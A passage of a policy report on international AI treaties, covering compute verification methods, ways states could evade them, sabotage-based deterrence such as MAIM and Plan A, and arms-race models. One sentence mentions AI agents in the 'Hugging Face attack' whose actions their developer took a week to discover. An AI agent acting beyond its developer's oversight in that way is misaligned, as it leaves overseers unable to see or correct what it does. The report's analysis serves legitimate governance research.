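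Another method is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, which slows training without anyone having to look at the program. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because chips that train a model together have to exchange huge updates, while chips that answer questions mostly send short texts. With a limit of 10 megabytes a second for each rack of chips, sending a full update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours.

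But developers can compress the updates. Covenant-72B's developers, who were training a much smaller model, shrank each update 146-fold and sent one only every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion weights, and each step took ten seconds, a rack would compute for five minutes and then transmit for about 46 minutes. Training would be ten times slower but still possible. Nobody has shown that the method works at that scale, which would require coordinating thousands of groups of chips instead of the 20 used for Covenant-72B.

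Inspectors could make this kind of cheating harder by regularly erasing the chips' memory, so that training progress could not build up. In an initial test by the engineering company Amodo Design, it took about a day to prove that one rack had been erased, and more than 100 terabytes seem to have been left untouched. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to under an hour, but engineers have not yet shown this, and the method is currently too slow for a data centre that has customers.

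The layers that depend on people need little new technology, but they are weaker when fewer people know the secret. If 500 people know of a violation and each has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it, there is a 92% chance that at least one will report it within a year. If only 50 people know, the chance is 22%. AI could weaken these layers by letting a government run a secret project with far fewer people.

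Satellite images are a useful supplement to other checks. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of two data centres, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. States could use such images to detect a false construction date, but not to tell which program a data centre is running.

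In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart concluded that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most other methods needed years of research. Later tests have made some parts look cheaper but have not shown that a complete system would withstand a state trying to defeat it. The AI Futures Project expects the technology for Plan A to take one to two years to develop (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Preparing them would be worthwhile even without a treaty in sight, because a government can't negotiate over tools that don't yet exist.

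### How much an inspector may see

A state can make itself easier to check by letting inspectors see more, but what they see may help a rival to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. When no level of access can show that a state is complying without leaving it too vulnerable, the two sides can't make a deal, even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

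Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. The watching state offers better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. Let λ be the chance that a year's secret effort succeeds, G the gain from success, k the cost of trying, and τ the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. Let S be what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, which limits the reward for restraint, and let d again be the value of next year's income relative to this year's. Restraint is possible if

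d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k.

The left-hand side is the expected loss of the reward. A state that cheats loses the reward if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because everyone can then see that it has armed. With d = 0.9, λ = 0.2, G = 5, k = 0.1 and S = 1, the watching state must detect at least 86% of attempts. If the deal saves twice as much (S = 2), 31% is enough. But with S = 1 and a 30% chance of success each year, even certain detection fails to deter cheating. This is a serious problem for AI if a hidden project could succeed within months.

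Inspection also has to be safe for the inspected state. If reaching the 86% would reveal weak points in that state's defences, its rival might gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three cases, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure Germany stayed weaker, but Britain feared inspections would expose its own weaknesses. Naval limits were easier to agree on then because spies could count large warships without inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements also covered weapons that each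 superpower could monitor for itself.

The model assumes that a state can prove its restraint by giving inspectors enough access. This is true of chips in a building, but less so of research, because a few people could work on a forbidden method after the inspectors left.

The ideal inspection tool reveals only the fact that inspectors need to check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe one from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement exists that could identify a harmful AI system before it does harm.

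Researchers are trying to build something close to it for computing. In one approach, the inspected state keeps the computer that re-runs the work, and inspectors see only digital fingerprints, which show whether two sets of data match but not what they contain. Daniel Reuter and colleagues propose limiting the data and computing that each job may use. Answering a question normally takes little of either, while a training run on a trillion words or word fragments would need roughly a million times as much data as even a very long question. The proposal is promising but new, and it still needs testing by people who are trying to cheat.

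If the inspectors own the computer instead, they can read the program, but the computer might leak secrets. Suppose engineers could restrict any hidden leak to 1,000 bits a second. Stealing a model with a trillion one-byte weights would then take about 250 years, but stealing a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. Leak limits therefore protect models much better than ideas, and the ideas may be worth more to a rival that has plenty of chips.

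Zero-knowledge proofs would in theory protect both. This cryptographic method lets one party prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data behind it. In small experiments, producing the proof took more than a million times as long as the original computation. This may be practical if inspectors ask for a proof of only one output in a billion, which would add about 0.1% to the data centre's computing load. But some cryptographers think each proof must also cover everything earlier in the conversation. With 10,000 earlier words, the proofs would require ten times the data centre's entire capacity. Researchers disagree about whether they can avoid this extra computation. Errors in past proof systems have also let users prove false statements.

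States could also test one another's models inside protected sections of a chip, which run only code that both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this soon but doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a well-funded government.

Declaring a data centre in the treaty's register gives rivals the location of a potential target, and cryptography cannot hide an address that is listed there. A state that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to leave some of its chips undeclared.

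### What hidden chips could do

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* reports that the plan would track 98.5% of AI chips through audited sites. The other 1.5% would be roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, based on a world stock of about 20 million. That stock is inferred from an April 2026 correction in which Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5%, from the total.

At full speed, that many chips could perform about 9.4 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. They would pass the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ in less than an hour. Training a dangerous model that needed 10²⁸ operations, the illustrative figure used earlier, would take about 13 months. Real training runs usually achieve less than half of full speed, so two or three years is more realistic.

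The table covers a range of hidden shares. In the last column, the cheating state can wait for better algorithms before it starts, assuming the operations needed fall by a factor of three each year.

| Hidden share | H100-equivalents | Operations a year at full speed | Time to 10²⁸ operations | Shortest time if algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 16 years | 3.5 years |
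| 0.5% | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 9.4 × 10²⁷ | 13 months | 13 months |
| 5% | 1 million | 3.1 × 10²⁸ | 4 months | 4 months |

Better tracking gives steadily smaller returns. Cutting the hidden share of chips from 1.5% to 0.1% leaves the cheating state with a fifteenth as many chips, but delays it by less than two and a half years if it can copy every improvement. It could do so under Plan A, because developers would have to publish their methods.

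These figures exaggerate the danger in one respect, because they are calculated as if one state held all the missing chips. Some would belong to other states, smugglers or companies with poor records. In the AI Futures Project's own scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million, or 0.25% of the total. A project of that size would fall far behind while others openly used about half of the world's chips for AI research and development. It would become dangerous during a pause, because it could continue its work while the others had to stop.

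A large hidden stock of chips would also need a lot of electricity. The Colossus data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 chips in early 2025 and used about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At the same rate, 300,000 chips would use 450 megawatts, though newer chips would need less for the same work.

A state could split the chips among just over 30 sites, each slightly below the 10,000 chips that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find. If 30 of these sites each still had an independent 10% chance of being found in a year, there would be a 96% chance of at least one being found. Splitting the chips also slows training, although Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with only 5,000 chips each might be able to train a large model together.

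Hiding a training run on ordinary electronics would be harder. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised chips.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN. If the parties registered every new chip, the hidden stock would stop growing. As the world total rose from 20 million chips to 200 million, a hidden stock of 300,000 would fall from 1.5% of the total to 0.15%. The main problem would remain the chips already sold, along with any factory that inspectors could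 not enter.

### What a cheating state would keep

A cheating state's advantage depends on more than its share of hidden chips, because the state could also expel the inspectors and use its declared chips. Suppose a state has 6 million declared H100-equivalents and 300,000 hidden ones. Under an agreement that only monitors chips, it could reach 10²⁸ operations within three weeks of leaving. If the declared chips stopped working when it left, it would need 13 months using only the hidden ones.

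Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) might let states check one another's use of AI chips. A FlexHEG is a secure processor attached to an AI chip that can record the chip's work or control which other chips it connects to. It might sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The parties could also make each chip stop working unless they renewed its permission every month. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

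A state would therefore gain least from cheating if the agreement covered nearly all chips and their permissions expired automatically. If it covered only the largest data centres, a cheating state could still use all the smaller ones, and a shutdown that someone had to trigger might fail in a crisis. But a rival that can disable a state's chips could also use that power to attack it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China stop the chips, which protects each against the other but also lets each shut down a third country's hospitals.

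### When there are more than two parties

In most verification designs, one state proves its compliance and another checks. A reader of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* asks whether an American agency would check Chinese data centres and a Chinese agency American ones, or whether a third body would check both. Either arrangement would be manageable with two powers. If five powers all inspected one another, there would be 20 inspection programmes, and each state would have to admit four foreign teams, any of which might include spies.

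A common inspectorate would have to deal with only five states and would raise fewer false alarms. If each inspection programme had a 5% chance of a serious false alarm in a year, 20 programmes would have a 64% chance of producing at least one, compared with 23% for five. Twenty programmes would also cost more, and the cost of monitoring affects how long an agreement can last.

However, all five states would have to trust the inspectorate. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations inspection teams in Iraq to gather intelligence for itself, which gave Iraq's earlier suspicions some support. An AI inspectorate would be even more useful to spies, because it would hold the secrets of every leading developer. It would need inspection teams of mixed nationality and equipment that each state could examine beforehand. Even then, a state with little expertise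 might not know whether a stronger state had tampered with the equipment.

Brazil and Argentina combine the two arrangements. In 1991 they set up a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects both countries' sites. Five AI powers could similarly share an inspectorate for routine work, with each keeping the right to send its own experts when it doubted the inspectorate's findings.

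Sharing evidence would help the weaker powers most. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let members fly over one another's territory with cameras, and any member could obtain copies of the photographs. A middle power could therefore judge an accusation without owning satellites. This matters in a multipolar world because a third power may benefit from a quarrel between two others, and could encourage one with a false accusation. Sharing the contents of data centres in the same way would be dangerous, since every extra recipient could leak them.

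A country's economic system affects which records inspectors can compare. In a market economy, a data centre leaves records with many separate companies, such as its chip supplier, electricity company, insurer and bank. A government that wanted to hide the data centre would have to persuade them all to lie. In a fully state-run economy, the government could write all the records itself and punish employees who spoke to inspectors. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from states, but this protection is hardest to provide where the state is also the employer.

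To check a state without private records, inspectors should rely mainly on outside evidence, such as foreign suppliers' sales and satellite images. There would be less of this evidence as the state learned to make its own chips and machinery, so it should accept permanent inspectors in its chip factories. A state that pays its citizens a dividend from AI would probably publish more accounts, but these would leave out a secret military data centre because they would cover data centres that earn money.

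Private companies have good records but claim trade secrecy, and their government may lack the legal power to open their buildings to foreign inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this through "managed access", which lets a company cover equipment or switch off screens as long as it finds another way to show that it is complying. The American law that carries out the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If an AI treaty allowed the same refusal, a government could use it to keep inspectors out of the data centres that other states most wanted to see.

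## Enforcement by threat

Verification can show that a state is breaking a treaty, but it can't make it stop. There is no world police force, so other states have to impose any penalty. Some strategists think threats could restrain states even without a treaty.

The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. They claim that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence before it succeeded, since the rival might use the technology to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. A government that expected sabotage would hold back. Sabotage could begin with secret interference in a training run and escalate through open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

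Enforcement by threat can keep the peace only if rivals can see a dangerous project, can disable it, are willing to act in time, and don't start a war by acting. Critics have disputed all four conditions.

### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, name "intelligence recursion" as an activity worth deterring. By this they mean AI research done entirely by AI systems, with each generation designing the next. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states would find it harder to monitor one another's progress than the proposal assumes.

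MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that limits on AI are hard to enforce by threatening sabotage. AI takes over research gradually, so a state can approach the forbidden point in steps too small to justify an attack. A model trained to write better software also gets better at AI research, and developers can add abilities after training. The strategy is also circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win a state the right to inspect its rival, but without inspections the state can't tell when to carry out the threat.

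Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies need little reason to watch rival laboratories, and that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a threat doesn't need an exact trigger. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the American power grid. The Hugging Face attack is also discouraging, because OpenAI took a week to discover what its own agents had done, and a foreign spy would usually see less than the developer.

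Poor visibility also leads to attacks on the wrong projects. Suppose one in twenty suspicious projects is a real recursion, and spies flag 90% of the real ones and 10% of the others. A state that attacked every flagged project would then hit a harmless one about two times out of three.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that states can already disable a rival's project. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. According to the MIRI essay, sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers who notice a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the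 United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped them.

The effect of destroying chips depends on whether the factories survive. If a state's stock of chips was doubling every nine months and the factories kept delivering, the state could replace a destroyed fraction f in

9 × log₂(1 + f) months.

An attack that destroyed 11% of the target's chips would set the target back about six weeks, and one that destroyed half would set it back a little over five months. Even if it lost every chip, it would regain its old total in nine months. Cutting off the supply of new chips therefore matters more than bombing data centres.

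In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that leaders would see the danger early enough to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that cyber forces already have the job of preparing sabotage, and that what people consider acceptable changes with the danger. They point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Even a threat that states believe may not deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Let s be its chance of finishing before the sabotage succeeds, G its gain from finishing, and P any punishment beyond the loss of the project. Trying pays if

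sG > (1 − s)P.

If the penalty for failure, P, is zero, any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. If the chance of success, s, is 20%, deterrence requires P to be at least a quarter of the gain from success, G, which might be dominance over the whole world. The MIRI essay concludes that a strong enough threat would have to target assets unrelated to AI, which makes war more likely. It adds that leaders who dislike risk might be easier to deter than this kind of calculation suggests.

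Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a determined state, because that state would have to spend money protecting its project and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack. They say the danger of escalation comes from the race itself, and that their proposal would reduce that danger by having states explain in advance what they would do at each stage. This is partly convincing, because a declining state has a reason to attack with or without a doctrine. But a public doctrine would also give every government a reason to keep attacks ready.

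Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, say that its minimal forms need no treaty, but that its more stable forms combine threats with verification and enforcement.

### How nuclear deterrence differs

In nuclear deterrence, the act that triggers retaliation is unmistakable. One critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A notes that radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect missiles and bombers, and that each side knows the other can see them. AI has no equivalent signal. The critic compares this to a government learning of a nuclear launch only when a panel of experts, known for disagreeing, decides that one has probably happened.

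Submarines let a nuclear power retaliate even after it has been attacked, so it doesn't have to hurry. Under MAIM, a state must attack a rival's project before it succeeds, because a rival with superintelligence might be able to block the attack. Each side therefore has a reason to act early, on weak evidence.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on a standing threat to strike first.

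Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and say that MAIM only has to work for some years, until states can move to a verified arrangement. The comparison favours their case, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and Russia do.

### Data centres built to be destroyed

Plan A proposes a treaty that would let the United States and China each destroy the other's new computing power, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its new ones in a country such as Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if troops came to seize a data centre, its staff would probably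 destroy the chips. The aim is to return both sides to roughly the computing power they had before the deal if it failed, with as little bloodshed as possible.

Zvi calls this a version of MAIM, but unlike someone sabotaging a secret project, the attacker knows where the target is, and the owner has agreed to leave it exposed. The threat covers only declared data centres built after the deal, so it can't stop a project on hidden chips. Plan A relies on keeping the open projects ahead of any hidden ones.

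The plan depends on countries being willing to host data centres. Zvi quotes a sceptic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that Canada is an easy target for the United States. Kokotajlo answers that another country could take Canada's place, and that poorer ones might welcome the money and influence. A host could also destroy the data centres itself, which would give it power over both sides.

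Speed is a bigger problem. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes a runaway improvement in AI five times as fast, one that would have taken a year before this growth would take two weeks in 2033. In 2040 it would take about half a day, so a government that deliberated for three days might act too late.

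The threat is weakest against a state that has already copied its models elsewhere. Suppose the United States secretly begins a recursion in Mongolia and keeps sending the improved models home, which takes minutes per copy. China finds out and destroys the data centres, and the United States destroys China's in return. The United States still has its improved models, and both countries still have the older chips that the plan lets them keep out of each other's reach.

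By Forethought's figures, the United States would have 1.75 times as much compute as China in 2040 before the attacks, and ten times as much after them. The attacks would greatly slow the American project, but would leave China further behind in the race that followed. If China cheated instead, the same exchange of attacks would help the United States. The threat therefore restrains China more than it restrains the United States, unless Chinese leaders care more about slowing AI down than about who wins.

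Copies of a model also make an attack harder to justify. Suppose a state rates the harm from losing its own data centres at 30 and the harm from a disaster caused by a rival's runaway project at 100. If an attack were certain to prevent the disaster, it would be worthwhile when the risk of disaster was above 30%, by the state's estimate. If copies reduced the attack's chance of success to half, the risk would have to exceed 60%. Below a 30% chance of success, an attack would never be worthwhile. Forethought thinks the attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because the rival could otherwise rebuild quickly. Most of both economies would then be at stake.

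Fear of retaliation kept the superpowers from attacking each other during the Cold War, but under Plan A it would discourage a state from punishing a breach.

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge, but sees this as an advantage because nobody would press the button over a tariff. He argues that if other governments were too unsure of the danger to act, the project would probably be less dangerous. That holds only if governments judge the danger well, but he says his greatest concern is that regulators will approve something unsafe.

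The Plan A critic fears that a state could use the button for unrelated reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain if both sides lost their chips. The plan also has no procedure for settling a dispute before the chips are destroyed, apart from the two presidents bargaining and threatening each other. One of Plan A's authors replies that even this would be a significant improvement on the present and invites others to design something better. A thin treaty's dispute body and deadlines could provide part of the missing procedure.

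Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically if they detect a breach. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could destroy much of both economies before anyone could check it. It would also conflict with Trump and Xi's reported understanding on human involvement in major military operations.

Forethought's preferred alternative is to stop building chips and let capability grow slowly through better algorithms, so there is less computing power to misuse if the deal fails. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable, but points out that states can't uninvent algorithms the way they can destroy data centres.

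### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would also watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium".

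Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving slowly and unevenly. An AI system might transform programming years before it changed biology, where researchers still have to test discoveries. If so, no single moment would let one state dominate the others, and the more likely danger would be a series of smaller disasters, which attacks on a rival's data centres can't prevent. In models of preventive war, a gradual shift in power is also much safer than a sudden one. Mazarr concedes that a sudden breakthrough could change everything, and that leaders might attack merely because they expected one.

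The promises would do little to stop a recursion already under way, and some of Mazarr's other measures would conflict with a treaty. He wants states to hide, disperse and protect their data centres. This makes a successful first strike harder, but inspectors need to know where the chips are, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival may see heavy protection as preparation for a race. A treaty could leave data centres open to inspection while members protected their hospitals, power grids and other targets of AI attacks.

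### Milder penalties

Most breaches would be too small for a threat of destruction to be credible. A state that reported an incident two days late would not expect to lose its data centres. The certain loss of 1% of national income would deter it more than a 1% chance of losing half. Kokotajlo expects states to use tariffs, extra controls and ordinary diplomatic pressure in such cases, but a treaty could set the penalties beforehand.

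| Penalty | How soon it hurts | Who can impose it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to foreign frontier models | Hours or days | The states whose companies run them | The target has good models of its own or uses open ones |
| No renewal of chip permits | Up to a month, if permits are monthly | Whoever issues the permits | The target uses hidden or older chips |
| No new chips | Months | All the main exporters together | The target makes its own |
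| Tariffs or a trade embargo | Months or years | Any large trading partner | Other countries trade with the target instead |

These timings are rough judgements. They suggest that trade penalties suit slow breaches, such as refusing to register new data centres. Only measures that affect models or installed chips are likely to work in time against a breakout that could succeed within months.

All these penalties would hurt a middle power more than they would hurt the United States or China. They may also weaken as AI improves, because a state with very capable systems could replace foreign goods and technology faster.

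Third countries can undermine a penalty even when a large state imposes it. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States stopped most of its grain sales to the Soviet Union. Argentina sold the Soviets much more grain than before, and President Reagan ended the embargo in 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. In a world with several suppliers of AI, each would be similarly tempted to sell to a state that another supplier had cut off.

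### Several powers holding the threat

Mutual destruction becomes much harder to arrange when a third power reaches the AI frontier. Forethought gives the example of Europe. If the United States could reach only some European data centres and China only the rest, neither could destroy them all. The United States would have to rely on China to punish Europe, and China and Europe might secretly cooperate against the United States.

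Each power may also wait for the others to carry out a threat, and if the threat is to destroy compute, the powers that wait could gain from it. If the United States and China destroyed each other's new data centres in 2040, the countries that held the other 45% of the world's compute would then hold most of what was left.

A proposal on an online forum would give several sovereign states a shared off-switch. A common organisation would run most of the world's advanced AI in a few remote, closely watched facilities, and could punish a member by cutting off its access first to models and then to compute. If the organisation failed to act, a minority of perhaps 30% of the members could shut down the chips. As a last resort, any state with the means could attack a facility.

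If several states share a switch and only a few must agree to use it, they are likely to act when needed, and no single government can abuse it. Suppose five states are watching a sixth, and each independently has a 60% chance of recognising a real danger. If any two can trigger the switch, they will act on a real danger 91% of the time. If three must agree, they will act 68% of the time, and if all five must agree, only 8%. If each state also has a 5% chance a year of wanting to use the switch for some unrelated reason, the yearly chance of abuse is 23% when one state can act alone but about 2% when two must agree. Allies tend to make the same mistakes and want the same things, so the real benefit would be smaller.

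Putting most of the world's AI under one organisation would require a very thick treaty and would override any economic system in which companies or citizens control their own compute. A thin treaty could include the shared switch without creating the organisation.

A state whose data centre fails has one obvious suspect in a world of two powers, but four in a world of five. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of sabotage deters a project regardless of who the saboteur would be. But a victim still needs to know who attacked it to decide whether to retaliate, and a third power could sabotage one rival in the hope that it would blame another. A treaty could allow easily reversed penalties, such as suspending access to models, on reasonable suspicion, but require shared evidence before any state destroyed anything.

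A coalition could also use a breach as a pretext to attack a rival's economic system. If a government owns its country's AI laboratories, rivals could blame any breach on state ownership and demand that it sell them. The United States used a technical breach as a pretext against Poland in 1982. The same penalty would affect economic systems differently. Shutting down data centres would first hurt investors in a private economy, but it would cut every citizen's income in a state that paid its citizens dividends from AI.

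The World Trade Organization tried to prevent such abuses by allowing retaliation only after a ruling, and roughly in proportion to the harm. But the system depended on the cooperation of its strongest members. The United States blocked new appointments to the appeals body until it could no longer hear cases in December 2019, and since then a losing country has been able to stall a ruling by appealing. Strong members can also block enforcement at the United Nations Security Council, as Russia and China did in February 2017 when they vetoed sanctions on Syria for using chemical weapons.

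An AI treaty should therefore not give the accused state or its allies a veto. Inspectors would have to name the clause the state had broken before any penalty began. The penalty would end when the breach did, and the coalition could not demand changes in who owned the AI or received its income.

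## When the patchwork tips into an arms race

A treaty's penalties can restrain one state that cheats, but they do little when every state is arming because the others are. A patchwork tips into an arms race when each state's best reply to the others' efforts is to increase its own, however large those efforts already are. These efforts might be accumulating chips, military spending or research that skips safety tests. States also react to one another before the tipping point, but their reactions shrink until the rivalry settles at some level, whereas past it each round of reactions is bigger than the last.

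### Richardson's model with several states

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, built one of the first mathematical models of an arms race. In his model, a state adds arms in reply to each rival's arsenal, with strength k. The cost of its own arsenal holds it back, with strength a. It also adds a fixed amount g each year because of grievances that have nothing to do with what its rivals own. If n equal states each have x units of arms, each arsenal changes every year by

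[(n − 1)k − a]x + g.

The race settles only if a, the restraint from cost, is greater than (n − 1)k, the urge to answer everyone else's arms. Otherwise the urge is at least as strong as the restraint at every level of arms. The table uses k = 0.3 and a = 0.8.

| Equal states | a − (n − 1)k | Outcome | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | Settles at 2g each | Half of a shock fades in 1.4 years |
| 3 | 0.2 | Settles at 5g each | Half of a shock fades in 3.5 years |
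| 4 | −0.1 | Grows without limit | Doubles in about 7 years |
| 5 | −0.4 | Grows without limit | Doubles in less than 2 years |

Arms levels settle among three states but not among four, even though no state has become more hostile, because the fourth gives each of the others one more arsenal to respond to. The danger also grows before this tipping point. Three states settle with two and a half times as many arms each as two states do, and take two and a half times as long to recover from a shock, such as one state's sudden order for a million chips.

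Grievances affect how heavily armed the states end up, but not whether the race settles. Richardson also allowed for goodwill, which makes the grievance term g negative. With four states and g = −1, arsenals shrink if they start below 10 units each and grow without limit if they start above. The same four states could therefore disarm or race, depending on whether goodwill develops before or after their arsenals pass that level.

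Economic systems matter mainly through a, which measures how strongly a state feels the cost of its arsenal. A government that has to persuade taxpayers or investors probably feels that cost more than one that owns the AI companies and keeps their income. When a differs between states, the race settles if the sum of k/(a + k) over all the states is less than 1. Two states with a = 0.8 contribute 0.55 between them, so a third must contribute less than 0.45, which means its a must be above 0.36. One state that feels costs less than half as strongly as the others can therefore tip all three into a race.

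A treaty can change any of the three numbers. Inspections can lower k, because governments no longer arm against things a rival might be hiding. Permits or taxes on new chips raise a. A state that gives up frontier AI in return for guaranteed access stops provoking the others, which lowers n. For four states with a = 0.8, lowering k from 0.3 to just under 0.27 would be enough to prevent an arms race. But at k = 0.25, each would still settle with four times as many arms as each of three states at k = 0.3.

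Alliances reduce the number of arsenals each state has to respond to. If four states pair off and stop arming against their partners, each responds to two rivals instead of three, and the race settles. Six states in two blocs of three would still race, because each would face three rivals. Blocs can also harden hostility, and if that raised k above 0.4, even the two pairs would race. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to cover alliances and peacekeeping, and many of its simulations never settled.

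Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The model has no budget limit, so its races go on forever, while real ones end in exhaustion, agreement or war. It also leaves out secrecy, the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, and the possibility that somebody wins. Nobody has measured k or a for AI, so the model can show which changes push states towards a race but not how close they are to one.

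### Races that somebody can win

States that believe the first superintelligence will settle their rivalry have a reason to take risks as well as to spend money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The teams could be states, and e would probably be higher between states that expected the winner to abolish the loser's economic system.

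Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team becomes slightly less safe, it is more likely to win, but the extra danger matters only in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. With more rivals, that deterrent is weaker, so each team takes more risk. The chance of disaster comes to

1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk when each team knows only its own capability and when all capabilities are public. The table applies their formulas to μ = 2 and full enmity (e = 1).

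| Racers | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With five racers, halving enmity cuts the three figures sharply, to 20%, 44% and 45%. Adding racers usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

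Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous in this model because teams can see when a race is close. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team cuts safety just enough to discourage the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Its safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), the risk of disaster is 10% with a lead of 0.9 and 90% with a lead of 0.1.

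Later work on states presents information more favorably. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but have reason to compete harder when they learn that they are close. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead gives a large chance of victory. These findings complicate Sarah Kreps's case for openness. They also create a problem for inspectors, because an inspection that proves both sides are keeping a treaty may also show them that they are almost level.

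The size of the gap also matters in two models from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, this works only if the gap is small enough that the leader has reason to share and large enough that the laggard has reason to give up the technology.

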